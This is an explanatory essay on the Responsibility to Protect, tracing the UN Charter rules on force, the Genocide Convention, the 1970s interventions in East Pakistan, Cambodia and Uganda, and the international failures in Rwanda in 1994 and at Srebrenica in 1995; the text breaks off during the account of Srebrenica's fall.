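# The Responsibility to Protect: What Its Record Shows About Outside Powers Defending People Who Cannot Defend Themselves

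## What the responsibility to protect is, and the problem it addresses

The responsibility to protect (R2P) is a commitment that United Nations member states made at a 2005 summit. Each state accepted a duty to protect its own people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The states also agreed to help one another do this, and said they were prepared to act together through the UN Security Council, by force if necessary, where a government plainly fails to protect its people. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, the commitment is political, though it rests on legal duties that states already had.

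R2P is one answer to an older question about what makes an outside power defend a population that cannot defend itself, and what follows when it does. Some people now ask the same question about humans, who might one day depend on some AI systems to protect them from other AI systems. The historical cases involve three parties. The protected population is the people at risk, who cannot defend themselves. The perpetrator is the government, armed group or other party that attacks or threatens them. The protector is an outside power that defends them or has promised to, even if it then stays away.

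The perpetrator of a mass atrocity is very often the victims' own government. According to a textbook chapter from E-International Relations, wars between states killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and governments killed even more of their own people. Yet the usual argument against outside intervention is that a state keeps its citizens safe. When a state kills its citizens, the rules against intervention that protect small countries from large ones also protect the government responsible.

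### The four crimes

Genocide has the narrowest definition of the four. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines it as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly moving its children to another group. According to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, intent is the hardest element to establish, and an intent to disperse a group or destroy its culture is not enough. The definition excludes political groups, so a government that murders hundreds of thousands of its opponents may not be committing genocide.

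Judges have applied the intent requirement strictly. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, found overwhelming evidence of massive killings across Bosnia during the 1990s war, but it found the intent to destroy only at Srebrenica.

The other three crimes do not require that intent. Crimes against humanity are murder, rape, deportation and similar acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, in war or in peace. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict, such as killing prisoners. Ethnic cleansing means driving a group out of an area by force or terror to make it ethnically uniform. Treaties define genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Defining the Four Mass Atrocity Crimes* (2018) explains,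 but no treaty defines ethnic cleansing. Because R2P covers all four, a government that wants to act does not have to prove genocide first, which can take courts a decade or more.

### The rules on force

R2P had to fit within the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1945. Article 2(4) forbids member states to threaten or use force against the territory or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". In 1945, a government's treatment of its own citizens seemed clearly to be such a matter. The article makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council impose sanctions and authorise force.

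Apart from Chapter VII, the Charter's main exception to the ban on force is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of states to defend themselves and each other "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". A population under attack from its own government is not a Member, so a foreign state cannot claim collective self-defence on its behalf.

That leaves the Security Council, which has fifteen member states. Under Article 39, it determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If there is, it can impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, transport and diplomatic relations. If it considers that these would be inadequate or have proved so, it can take military action under Article 42. Article 39 does not mention cruelty inside one country, so the Council can use these powers against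 a massacre at home only if it finds that the massacre threatens peace more widely, for example because large numbers of refugees are crossing a border. It has no obligation to make that finding. It also has no army. The drafters expected members to provide forces through special agreements under Article 43, but no state ever concluded one. In practice, the Council authorises force and depends on states to volunteer forces.

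A Security Council decision to act must also avoid a veto. Under Article 27, a substantive decision needs nine votes, including those of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, but its vote against does. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully under Chapter VI. The Charter imposes no such duty under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself or a government it supports. On paper, going through a regional alliance does not avoid the veto, because Article 53 also requires the Council's authorisation for enforcement by regional organisations.

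Most UN soldiers have served in peacekeeping rather than enforcement missions. The UN improvised peacekeeping, which its Charter does not mention. Peacekeepers normally deploy with the host government's consent, to hold a ceasefire or protect civilians, and traditionally fire only to defend themselves or their mandate. Enforcement needs no consent and may mean fighting the host government's army. The type of mission affects how many troops go, what weapons they bring and what their commanders believe they may do. If a party that consented to a peacekeeping mission begins a massacre, the peacekeepers there are probably too few and too lightly armed to stop it. Peacekeepers were in roughly this position in Rwanda in 1994 and at Srebrenica in 1995.

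Humanitarian intervention is force used in another state without its government's consent, with the stated aim of saving people there. An archived essay from E-International Relations argues that it is unlawful without Security Council authorization. On a plain reading, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter contains no exception for it, and in a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ held that force was not an appropriate way to ensure respect for human rights. The essay also argues for strictness because humanitarian claims are easy to abuse. Hitler, for example, cited the persecution of German minorities when he seized the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. The essay therefore counts an intervention as humanitarian only if the intervener has no self-interest in it.

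That test seems too strict to be very useful. Governments rarely send soldiers to die without some reason of their own, and a protector with no stake in the outcome may also be the first to leave. The worry about abuse is harder to dismiss. The textbook chapter responds that there is little evidence that the gradual spread of collective action into human protection has increased disorder, but this mostly defends action through the Council and gives much less support to a state acting alone.

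### What the Genocide Convention asks of states

The Genocide Convention appears to offer a firmer legal basis, since its parties undertake in Article I "to prevent and to punish" genocide. The article does not specify how they must do so, as the International Court of Justice (2022) observed in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia. A state that believes genocide is happening elsewhere may call on the UN to act, under Article VIII, or bring a dispute to the ICJ, under Article IX. It may also try diplomacy, directly or through a regional body, and none of these steps commits it to send troops.

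In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court had held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but does not have to succeed. A state breaches this duty if it manifestly fails to use those means and genocide then occurs, even without proof that it could have stopped the killing. Serbia had financed and armed the Bosnian Serb forces and had influence over them that no other party to the Convention had, and its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk at Srebrenica. They did nothing, and the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, though not for committing it.

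This reasoning places the heaviest duty on the state with the most influence over the perpetrator. That state is often the perpetrator's patron, which is the least likely to want to use its influence. A distant government with few ties to either side has a much lighter duty and would presumably be hard to find in breach. The Court awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because it could not be sure that Serbian efforts would have averted it. It treated its declaration of the breach as sufficient.

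A provisional order from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) weighs clearly against reading a right to invade into the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent genocide. When Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin said the purpose was to protect people from "genocide" in the Donbas region. The ICJ said in March that it had no evidence to substantiate the allegation. It also said it was "doubtful" that the Convention authorises one state to use force on another's territory to prevent or punish an alleged genocide, and that states must carry out the duty to prevent within the limits of international law. The order was not a final ruling, and the case will not settle the question, because the Court decided in 2024 that it lacked jurisdiction under the Convention over the lawfulness of Russia's use of force.

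The Convention has worked better as a basis for lawsuits, but slowly. In November 2019 Gambia, a West African state with no direct connection to the events, sued Myanmar over its army's campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The International Court of Justice allowed the suit in 2022 because all parties to the Convention share a "common interest" in preventing genocide, according to the case history in *ICJ*, published by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was its first such finding against any state, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

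The judgment came nine years after the army's 2017 campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The Court ordered Myanmar to allow their safe return and to pay compensation. If Myanmar refuses, Gambia can turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the Charter, but the Council has never used its power to enforce an ICJ judgment, and a permanent member could veto any attempt. Human Rights Watch reports that the Myanmar military continues to commit war crimes against the Rohingya who remain.

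### Three interventions in the 1970s

Long before R2P was drafted, states sometimes invaded a neighbour and ended mass killing there. The three clearest cases are India in East Pakistan, Vietnam in Cambodia and Tanzania in Uganda. All three governments justified their invasions mainly as self-defence.

In March 1971 the Pakistani army began killing civilians in East Pakistan, a province separated from the rest of the country by India, after a party that wanted autonomy for the province won the national election. The archived essay from E-International Relations estimates that about 7,000 people died in a single night and about one million by December; other estimates of the total range from about 300,000 to three million. Roughly ten million refugees fled to India, which armed and trained Bengali guerrillas. On 3 December Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, and India launched a full invasion.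 The Pakistani forces in the east surrendered thirteen days later, and the province became Bangladesh.

India's delegate spoke in the Security Council of rescuing the people of East Bengal, but India's legal case rested on Pakistan's attack and on the burden of the refugees, which India described as a form of aggression. Most governments were unpersuaded. After the Soviet Union, India's ally, vetoed the Council's calls for a ceasefire, the General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops. Opinion shifted quickly once Pakistan had lost, and dozens of states recognised Bangladesh within months.

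Vietnam got a far worse reception when it invaded Cambodia in December 1978. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that had ruled Cambodia since 1975, had caused roughly 1.5 to 2 million deaths through execution, starvation and forced labour, and had raided Vietnamese border villages. Vietnam took the capital, Phnom Penh, within two weeks. Its government claimed that there had been two separate wars, its own defence of the border and an uprising by Cambodians against their rulers. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members voted for a draft resolution calling on foreign forces to withdraw, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. France's delegate warned that it was dangerous to treat a detestable regime as a justification for invasion, since every government would then depend on its neighbours' judgment. China attacked northern Vietnam in February 1979. The Khmer Rouge government kept Cambodia's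 seat at the UN, and from 1982 a coalition that included the Khmer Rouge held it. Vietnamese troops stayed until 1989, which made the claim of self-defence less convincing.

Tanzania had the simplest claim. Idi Amin, whose regime in Uganda had killed perhaps 300,000 people (estimates vary widely), sent his army across the border in October 1978 and declared a strip of Tanzania annexed. President Julius Nyerere's forces drove the Ugandans out, then marched on with Ugandan exiles and took the capital, Kampala, in April 1979. Nyerere used much the same argument as Vietnam, separating Tanzania's war of defence from the Ugandans' own war against Amin. Removing a government is hard to justify as a response to a border raid, but few states objected. Nigeria and Sudan criticised Tanzania at a summit of African states, the Security Council passed no resolution against it, and many states soon recognised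 Uganda's new government.

The three cases do little to establish a legal right of humanitarian intervention, as the essay argues. A practice becomes customary law when states follow it and believe the law entitles them to, and the three intervening states avoided claiming such a right. Nor did the reactions to the interventions depend on how many lives were saved. The Khmer Rouge was probably the deadliest of the three regimes, yet Vietnam was punished the longest for removing it, largely because China and the United States saw Vietnam as an extension of Soviet power. Amin, by contrast, had few allies left by 1979 to object to his removal.

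The motives of the states that intervened are at least as informative as the law. Each was a neighbour that had already been attacked or had taken in large numbers of refugees. By the time they intervened, the killing had gone on for about nine months in East Pakistan, more than three years in Cambodia and some eight years in Uganda. It seems unlikely that Nyerere would have sent his army to Kampala if Amin had not attacked Tanzania.

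## Rwanda, 1994: a UN force cut back while the killing went on

When the killing began in Rwanda in April 1994, the United Nations already had about 2,500 soldiers in the country. Over the next hundred days, Hutu extremists and their followers killed roughly 800,000 people, most from the Tutsi minority. Two weeks into the massacres, the Security Council voted to withdraw nearly all the troops. The fullest account of how this happened comes from an independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, which the UN appointed in 1999 and gave unrestricted access to its files.

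The UN troops had come to supervise a peace agreement. Hutu-led governments had ruled Rwanda since independence in 1962, and many Tutsi had fled abroad. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees in Uganda, invaded. In August 1993 the two sides signed the Arusha Agreement, agreeing to share power and merge their armies. The agreement called for a neutral international force to guarantee security across the country, track down arms caches and help neutralise armed gangs.

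### A small mission and an early warning

The force that arrived could do little of this. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the UN's reconnaissance mission and later commanded the force, estimated that it would need 4,500 troops. UN officials cut the figure before it reached the Council because they expected a refusal. They were probably right, since the US delegation had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and even France, which wanted a UN mission, thought 1,000 would do. On 5 October 1993 the Council created the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR) in Resolution 872, with a planned strength of about 2,500. The Council dropped the task of recovering weapons and asked the mission only to contribute to the security of Kigali, the capital, inside a weapons-free area "established by the parties". UNAMIR requested 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight,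 five of which were roadworthy.

On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, the militia linked to the president's party. The man had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected the purpose was their extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the mission. The informant offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected his family. Dallaire admitted it might be a trap but intended to act within 36 hours.

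Kofi Annan, who then headed UN peacekeeping, and his deputy Iqbal Riza refused permission for a raid because they thought it went beyond the mandate and wanted to avoid anything "that might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". They told Dallaire to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, on the assumption that he knew nothing about it, and to inform the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. Habyarimana promised to investigate and never reported back. The president of his party reportedly had weapons handed out faster. Nobody told the Security Council about the cable.

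Seizing 135 weapons would not have stopped a genocide, since the government had imported some 20,000 rifles and 500,000 machetes in the previous two years. In February UN headquarters did allow searches alongside the Rwandan police, but the police tipped off the militias, and by mid-March the peacekeepers had found 16 weapons and 100 grenades. The United Nations inquiry accepted Annan's reading of the mandate, because the Council had deliberately weakened the mandate. Its main criticism was that officials decided the mandate was too weak for the danger but never asked the Council to change it. The refusal to allow the seizure also showed the extremists that UNAMIR would not confront them.

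UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali did use one form of pressure, repeatedly warning Habyarimana that the force would leave unless the parties formed the transitional government. On 1 March he told the president's envoy that it could be gone within 15 days. But according to the informant, the extremists were trying to bring about a withdrawal, so for them the threat was closer to an incentive.

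### The first two weeks

On the evening of 6 April, unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali, killing him. Within an hour the Presidential Guard was setting up roadblocks. The next morning soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and several other politicians whom UNAMIR had agreed to guard. They disarmed ten Belgian peacekeepers sent to protect her, took them to an army camp and killed them.

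UNAMIR had orders not to fire until fired upon. Most of its units had enough drinking water for only one or two days, and within days the Bangladeshi contingent had stopped responding to headquarters. About 2,000 people took refuge with Belgian troops at a technical school in Kigali while militiamen and soldiers waited outside. On 11 April French troops evacuated the foreigners from the school, and the Belgians left too, after trying to hide their departure from the refugees. The men outside then massacred many of those who remained. The inquiry concluded that, in some cases, civilians who had trusted UNAMIR were in greater danger after it left than they would otherwise have been.

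France, Belgium, Italy and the United States had meanwhile sent troops to evacuate their own citizens. Within four days of the crash, about 1,000 European soldiers, mainly French and Belgian, were in Kigali, and another 1,100 were less than two hours away by air. The troops left after they finished the evacuation.

On 12 April Belgium's foreign minister told Boutros-Ghali that Belgium was withdrawing its contingent and preferred that the whole mission leave too. His government then lobbied Council members to end the mission. Nigeria, speaking for the non-aligned states, proposed strengthening UNAMIR instead. According to the UN secretariat's notes, the United States would at first accept only a withdrawal, but then agreed to the token presence that Britain and Russia favoured. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously, in Resolution 912, to reduce the force to about 270. Around 450 stayed,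 and even that small force gave some protection to thousands of people in the capital.

### A reversal without troops

Eight days later Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider, writing that the massacres had killed an estimated 200,000 people. Until then, the Council and his own officials had concentrated on arranging a ceasefire between the government and the RPF. A ceasefire would not have stopped the massacres behind the government's lines.

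The Council took until 17 May to agree on Resolution 918, which raised UNAMIR's authorised strength to 5,500. The United States wanted to begin with one battalion and some observers, and to make the mission depend on the consent of the parties, including the government that was carrying out the genocide. That government also held a seat on the Council that year and took part in the discussions. After the vote, almost no country offered troops. A few African governments were willing to send some if others would equip and pay for them. On 25 July, UNAMIR had 550 soldiers, a tenth of its authorised strength.

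France then offered to act separately. On 22 June the Council authorised a French-led operation under Chapter VII, by ten votes with five abstentions, and France soon assembled thousands of troops. Operation Turquoise set up a protected zone in the south-west. It probably saved thousands of lives, but it came eleven weeks after the killing started, when most of the victims were already dead. France had supported the Rwandan army before the genocide, so the RPF distrusted the operation. Dallaire had to evacuate 42 of his own peacekeepers, who came from Congo, Senegal and Togo, because the RPF was angry that their countries were taking part. The United Nations inquiry regretted that France and its partners had not given the Turquoise troops to UNAMIR, which had been asking for troops for more than a month.

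### Why capable states held back

Many of the Council's members were thinking of Somalia. In June 1993 Somali militiamen had killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu on 3 and 4 October. The Council created UNAMIR the day after that battle ended. When the Council discussed reinforcing the mission in April 1994, Britain argued that Somalia had shown how quickly conditions could become dangerous. In May President Clinton approved a directive that set strict conditions on American support for UN peacekeeping. Belgium decided to withdraw after its own men were murdered, so the extremists' plan to drive it out worked much as the informant had described.

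Rwanda also mattered little to the governments that could have moved a brigade there, as many of the people the inquiry interviewed said. The countries that invaded their neighbours in the 1970s had suffered attacks or taken in millions of refugees, but the United States and Britain faced neither problem. France had an interest in Rwanda, but it favoured the government side.

Several governments avoided the word genocide. On 30 April the Council issued a statement that copied the Genocide Convention's definition almost exactly but left out the term. In June, after China objected, members changed "genocide" in a draft resolution to "acts of genocide". A declassified Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May recorded State Department lawyers' worry that a finding of genocide could commit the United States to do something. The fear seems legally exaggerated, since the Convention does not oblige its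 parties to send troops. Avoiding the word was probably more a symptom of the reluctance to intervene than a cause of it. Boutros-Ghali called the killing a genocide on American television on 4 May and in a formal report at the end of the month, but troops still did not come.

Governments could claim ignorance only for a short time. In The Foreign Service Journal (2019), an American diplomat recalled that the embassy in Kigali had warned Washington to expect massive political violence, more from intuition than from hard data, but had not foreseen its scale. Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, has argued that Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide before about 20 April. Press reports at first described a civil war centred on Kigali, and as late as 18 April they put the dead at around 20,000. Kuperman's argument is fair for the countryside, but on 8 April UNAMIR had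 already reported to New York a "very well planned, organized, deliberate" campaign of terror that included the massacre of Tutsi. By the time the Council cut the force, Human Rights Watch was estimating up to 100,000 dead.

Annan, who was Secretary-General when the inquiry reported, accepted the general verdict. In the United Nations' *Statement on Receiving the Report of the Independent Inquiry* (1999), he said that the whole international community had failed to honour its obligation to prevent genocide.

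### Whether troops could have arrived in time

In May 1994 two US senators reported that Dallaire had said he could have prevented most of the killing with troops and the right mandate. A panel of senior officers met in 1997 to test this claim. The resulting study, *Preventing Genocide* (1998) by Feil, a US Army colonel, concluded more cautiously that 5,000 well-equipped troops, drawn mainly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April, "could have significantly altered the outcome". Feil thought they could have stopped the violence around the capital and prevented its spread to the countryside.

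The officers disagreed about how to use such a force. Dallaire wanted to fly two battalions into Kigali, bring in others by air and by road from Uganda, and stop the genocide first. He expected the RPF to stop fighting once the massacres ended. Some panellists doubted that. The RPF was winning, and a force that acted only against the killers would look like its ally. They also doubted that foreign soldiers could tell killers from victims, when the killers themselves had to check identity cards. They preferred to land everyone at once, seize key points across the country and halt all violence, including the RPF's advance. Feil did not dwell on the risk that the troops might stop the RPF but fail to control the countryside, which would have protected the government while the massacres continued.

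Kuperman's objection was mainly about time. He estimated that Rwanda had 650,000 Tutsi before the genocide and that about 150,000 survived, so roughly 500,000 died. (Others give higher totals, but what matters here is the timing.) About half of the victims were dead by 21 April, and about 300,000 Tutsi were still alive at the end of the month. His figures imply roughly this pace:

| Period | Tutsi killed | Average per day |
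|---|---|---|
| 7 to 20 April | 250,000 | 18,000 |
| 21 to 30 April | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| May to mid-July | 150,000 | 2,000 |

He then worked out how long a large American force would have taken to arrive. About 13,500 troops with 200 helicopters and other equipment weighed about 26,550 tons. The airfields in Kigali and in Uganda might have handled 800 tons a day, so the airlift alone would have lasted 33 days. Paratroopers could have taken Kigali airport about four days after the order, and enough troops to police the city could have arrived within two weeks. The force would have halted the large massacres in the countryside only in the fourth or fifth week. If the president had given the order around 20 April, those massacres would have stopped between 15 and 25 May, and about 125,000 people, a quarter of the victims, would have been saved. A lighter force of 6,000 that avoided the battle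 zones might have saved 100,000.

Feil's airlift estimate looks optimistic next to Kuperman's. Feil thought a brigade of 5,000 would need 90 to 100 flights, while Kuperman put his force of 6,000 at 10,000 tons. Moving that weight in Feil's number of flights would mean carrying 100 tons or more on each, well above what planners normally load on even the largest American transport aircraft. Feil must have had a much lighter force in mind, or he undercounted.

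Supposing that Clinton had given the order earlier does little to reconcile the two. If he had given it on 7 April and everything else in Kuperman's schedule had stayed the same, the massacres in the countryside would have ended between 2 and 12 May instead of 15 and 25 May. By then the killing had slowed to about 2,000 a day, so ending it thirteen days sooner would have saved only about 25,000 more people.

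The estimates differ far more on whether the killing would have stopped before soldiers reached it. Feil believed that seizing key points quickly would have changed the perpetrators' political calculations. If this had ended the killing everywhere as soon as a light brigade began operating, about a week after the order, an order on 7 April would have saved around 375,000 people, three-quarters of the victims. An order on 21 April, the last day of Feil's window, would have saved about 180,000, or a little over a third. So even on his assumption, a government would have had to decide within the first week or so to prevent most of the deaths.

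Kuperman thought this kind of deterrence unlikely because the organisers were already guilty and had little to gain by stopping halfway. They killed faster when the RPF approached, and they spread false reports of a Western intervention to urge people to finish the killing. But some of his own evidence suggests otherwise. The killers generally avoided large massacres where foreigners were watching, as at the Amahoro stadium in Kigali, which UN troops guarded. Butare, a southern province with many Tutsi, stayed fairly calm until the government removed its Tutsi prefect on 18 April, and tens of thousands died there in the following days. In neighbouring Gitarama, large-scale killing began only when government forces arrived around 21 April. In both provinces the leaders had to push for the massacres, and foreign troops who controlled the capital by mid-April might have stopped them. An early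 order would therefore probably have saved more than a quarter of the victims, though perhaps not most of them.

The two sides disagree less about what UNAMIR could have done before April. Kuperman, who elsewhere warns that promises of rescue can encourage rebellion, thought that reinforcing it months earlier would have had a good chance of averting the genocide. It would have needed about 3,500 more capable troops in Kigali, armoured vehicles and the authority to seize weapons without the police. That would have put about 5,000 troops in the capital alone, only slightly more than Dallaire's team had recommended for the whole country in 1993. Belgium asked for a stronger mandate in early 1994, but the United States and Britain blocked it because of the cost and the danger to peacekeepers.

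### How the genocide ended

The RPF ended the genocide by winning the war. Its battalion in Kigali, stationed there under the peace agreement, demanded a halt to the killing of civilians on 7 April and began fighting when the government side ignored the demand. Its main force of about 20,000, which had few vehicles and no aircraft, advanced from the north and took the east of the country by late April. The RPF captured Kigali on 4 July. By 18 July it held all of Rwanda except the French zone, and it declared a ceasefire.

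Rescuing Tutsi was only one of the RPF's aims in the war. In May it said that a UN force of 5,500 was too large and that only people in the south-west might still need UN protection. With victory in sight, it had little reason to welcome foreign troops who might freeze the front line. Its soldiers also killed civilians. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights reported summary executions that others described to him as acts of revenge.

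More than a million Hutu fled to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) as the RPF advanced. Men who had organised the genocide went with them, took control of the refugee camps and began training for a return, supported in part by food from aid agencies. By then about three-quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi were dead.

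## Srebrenica, 1995: a safe area that was not defended

A year after the genocide in Rwanda, UN troops were again unable to protect the people around them. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the Security Council had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Unlike most of those in Rwanda, the peacekeepers stayed, but they were few and short of supplies, and they never fired directly at the attackers. *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) is the official UN account by Annan, who was partly judging his own department because he had run peacekeeping for much of the war.

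### How the town became a safe area

Bosnia became independent from Yugoslavia in 1992. Leaders of its Serb minority, armed and funded by Serbia, went to war for their own territory and drove out the Bosnian Muslims, or Bosniacs, who lived there. The fighting displaced about a million people in its first 60 days. The Council's 1991 arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia favoured the Serbs, who dominated the Yugoslav army. The United Nations Protection Force (UNPROFOR) was in Bosnia mainly to support aid deliveries.

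Srebrenica was a Bosniac enclave surrounded by Serb-held land. Its fighters attacked Serb villages in the first winter of the war, and Serb forces responded with an offensive that squeezed 50,000 to 60,000 people into about 150 square kilometres and destroyed the town's water supply. In March 1993 General Philippe Morillon, the UN commander in Bosnia, visited the town, and for two days the residents refused to let him leave. Before leaving, he told a crowd that they were under UN protection and that he would not abandon them, although the Security Council had made no such decision.

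Sadako Ogata, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, wrote on 2 April that the UN could save the people in the town either by bringing in more peacekeepers and far more aid or by organising a large evacuation. UN convoys had already begun taking people out, and some had died in the crush to board the trucks. The Bosnian government opposed the evacuations because they helped the Serbs empty the area of Muslims. About 8,000 to 9,000 people got out before the convoys stopped. President Alija Izetbegović later said that his government had been wrong to restrict the evacuations.

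In Resolution 819, on 16 April 1993, the Security Council demanded that all parties treat Srebrenica as a safe area free from armed attack and that Bosnian Serb units withdraw. It acted under Chapter VII, but the only task it gave the peacekeepers was to increase their presence to monitor the humanitarian situation. UN officials told UNPROFOR's commander that the resolution did not oblige him to establish or protect the area. In May the Council added Sarajevo and four other towns to the list of safe areas.

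Resolution 836, on 4 June, went further by giving UNPROFOR the task "to deter attacks against the safe areas" and authorising it, "acting in self-defence", to use force in reply to bombardments or armed incursions. It also allowed member states to support UNPROFOR with air power. The drafters avoided the words "protect" and "defend", and the resolution did not oblige any government to send troops or aircraft.

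Council members described the text very differently. Russia's delegate said that UN forces would now stop any attack with all necessary means. Venezuela, which abstained along with Pakistan, predicted that the areas would not be safe at all. Annan traced the vagueness to a split among the members. Countries with troops in Bosnia, such as Britain and France, resisted anything that might bring those troops into combat with the Serbs. Countries without troops there pressed for stronger language, and the resulting compromise combined strong wording with a weak force.

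### 34,000 troops or 7,600

UNPROFOR's commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks. Boutros-Ghali passed this figure to the Council, together with a "light option" of 7,600. He warned that the smaller force could not guarantee the defence of the safe areas and would rely on the threat of air attack. Britain had already objected strongly to a UN estimate of 32,000 and preferred about 5,000. On 18 June 1993 the Council approved the light option, which was less than a quarter of the commander's estimate.

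None of the resolution's five sponsors (France, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States) at first offered troops to carry it out. Pakistan and Bangladesh together offered more than 4,000 but could not equip them. Nearly seven months after the vote, fewer than 3,000 of the 7,600 extra troops had arrived. None were meant for Srebrenica, because Boutros-Ghali had judged the force already there sufficient under the light option. A Nordic battalion was supposed to relieve the Canadians in the town, but its commander refused on instructions from Sweden. The Dutch took over in early 1994.

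Even with the extra 7,600 troops, the light option would have left a smaller ground force that depended more on air power but was also more exposed to reprisals when NATO used it. The sponsors understood this and asked that air strikes be started "with the greatest restraint". In May 1995, after NATO bombed ammunition depots near the Bosnian Serb headquarters, the Serbs took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage and chained some of them to likely targets.

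### Weapons in return for protection

While the Council was making demands of the Serbs, UNPROFOR's officers were negotiating with them. The Serbs were about to take Srebrenica when UNPROFOR arranged an agreement, which the commanders of the two armies, Sefer Halilović and Ratko Mladić, signed on 18 April 1993. The Bosniacs would hand their arms to UNPROFOR in return for a ceasefire, a company of peacekeepers, access for aid and the evacuation of the badly wounded. According to Halilović, Izetbegović understood this as giving up weapons in exchange for UN protection. A second agreement on 8 May covered the whole enclave and neighbouring Žepa, and committed the Serbs to pull back their heavy weapons once the Bosniacs had disarmed.

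The bargain probably saved the town that spring. Council members who visited a week after the first agreement thought that 25,000 people could have been massacred without it. But neither army kept to it. Halilović ordered his men not to give up anything that worked, and they surrendered about 300 weapons, many of them broken, along with a few heavy weapons that had almost no ammunition. UN headquarters advised against searching houses for weapons. UNPROFOR then announced that the demilitarisation had succeeded. The Serbs kept their artillery and tanks around the enclave and went on blocking convoys.

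By 1995 the town had 3,000 to 4,000 Bosniac fighters, more than the 1,000 to 2,000 Serbs who normally maintained the siege. The Bosniacs had little training, poor communications and no heavy weapons except a few anti-tank missiles that they did not know how to use. The peacekeepers tried to disarm any armed Bosniac they met, with limited success. The Serbs complained constantly of raids from the safe area, and in 1994 Boutros-Ghali worried that Bosnian troops were using the safe areas to rest, train and fire on Serb positions. According to the United Nations report, the largest raid from Srebrenica while it was a safe area seems to have been an attack on the village of Višnjica on 26 June 1995, which killed up to four Serbs. The raiders also stole about 100 sheep. Several leaders in the town had opposed such raids because they would give the Serbs a pretext.

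When the Serb offensive began on 6 July, the Bosniacs asked for their weapons back and the Dutch commander refused. One of his superiors later explained that defending the enclave was UNPROFOR's responsibility, not the Bosniacs'. That was a much broader view of the UN's duty than its officials had taken in 1993, and the UN did not act on it in the five days after the offensive began. At Žepa, Ukrainian peacekeepers did return the weapons. Žepa held out until 25 July and most of its people survived, though it was smaller and more rugged than Srebrenica, and by then news of the massacre was spreading.

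A few hundred old weapons would not have stopped tanks, so disarming probably did little direct military harm. The promise of protection that came with it may have done more, because it gave people a reason to stay and wait for help. Annan (2000) said in *Srebrenica Tragedy Will Forever Haunt United Nations History* that they had "been led to believe that the United Nations would ensure their safety".

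### The Dutch battalion and the two keys

The Dutch battalion, known as Dutchbat, had about 600 soldiers in the enclave in early 1995, about 300 of them infantry. They watched a boundary of some 50 kilometres from eight observation posts, each usually with seven soldiers and one armoured vehicle. The posts were painted white to be visible and were not built to withstand an attack.

The Serbs controlled every road in. They cut off fuel in February, so the Dutch patrolled on foot. From late April they let no Dutch soldier in or out, so about 150 men on leave could not return. Fresh food stopped arriving in May. In June the UN refugee agency could bring in only 30 per cent of the food it had planned for the population. The Dutch commander, Lieutenant Colonel Thom Karremans, reported that month that his battalion could no longer respond to anything and was itself a hostage. His reports do not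 appear to have reached UNPROFOR's leaders in Zagreb.

Air power was supposed to make up for this weakness. Under a procedure agreed in August 1993, the UN and NATO both had to approve an air strike, an arrangement known as the dual key. UN officials also distinguished air strikes, which could hit distant targets to put pressure on the Serbs, from close air support, which protected peacekeepers under attack. Even a request for close air support had to go from Srebrenica through Tuzla and Sarajevo to Zagreb, and each headquarters could stop it. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's civilian head in the region, held the UN key in Zagreb. After the hostage crisis, the force commander there, the French general Bernard Janvier, treated air power as a last resort.

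### Six days in July

On 6 July the Serbs shelled the enclave and fired tank rounds at an observation post in the south. Karremans asked for close air support. His superiors in Tuzla agreed, but the chief of staff in Sarajevo, also a Dutchman, discouraged the request because he did not think the attack met Janvier's criteria.

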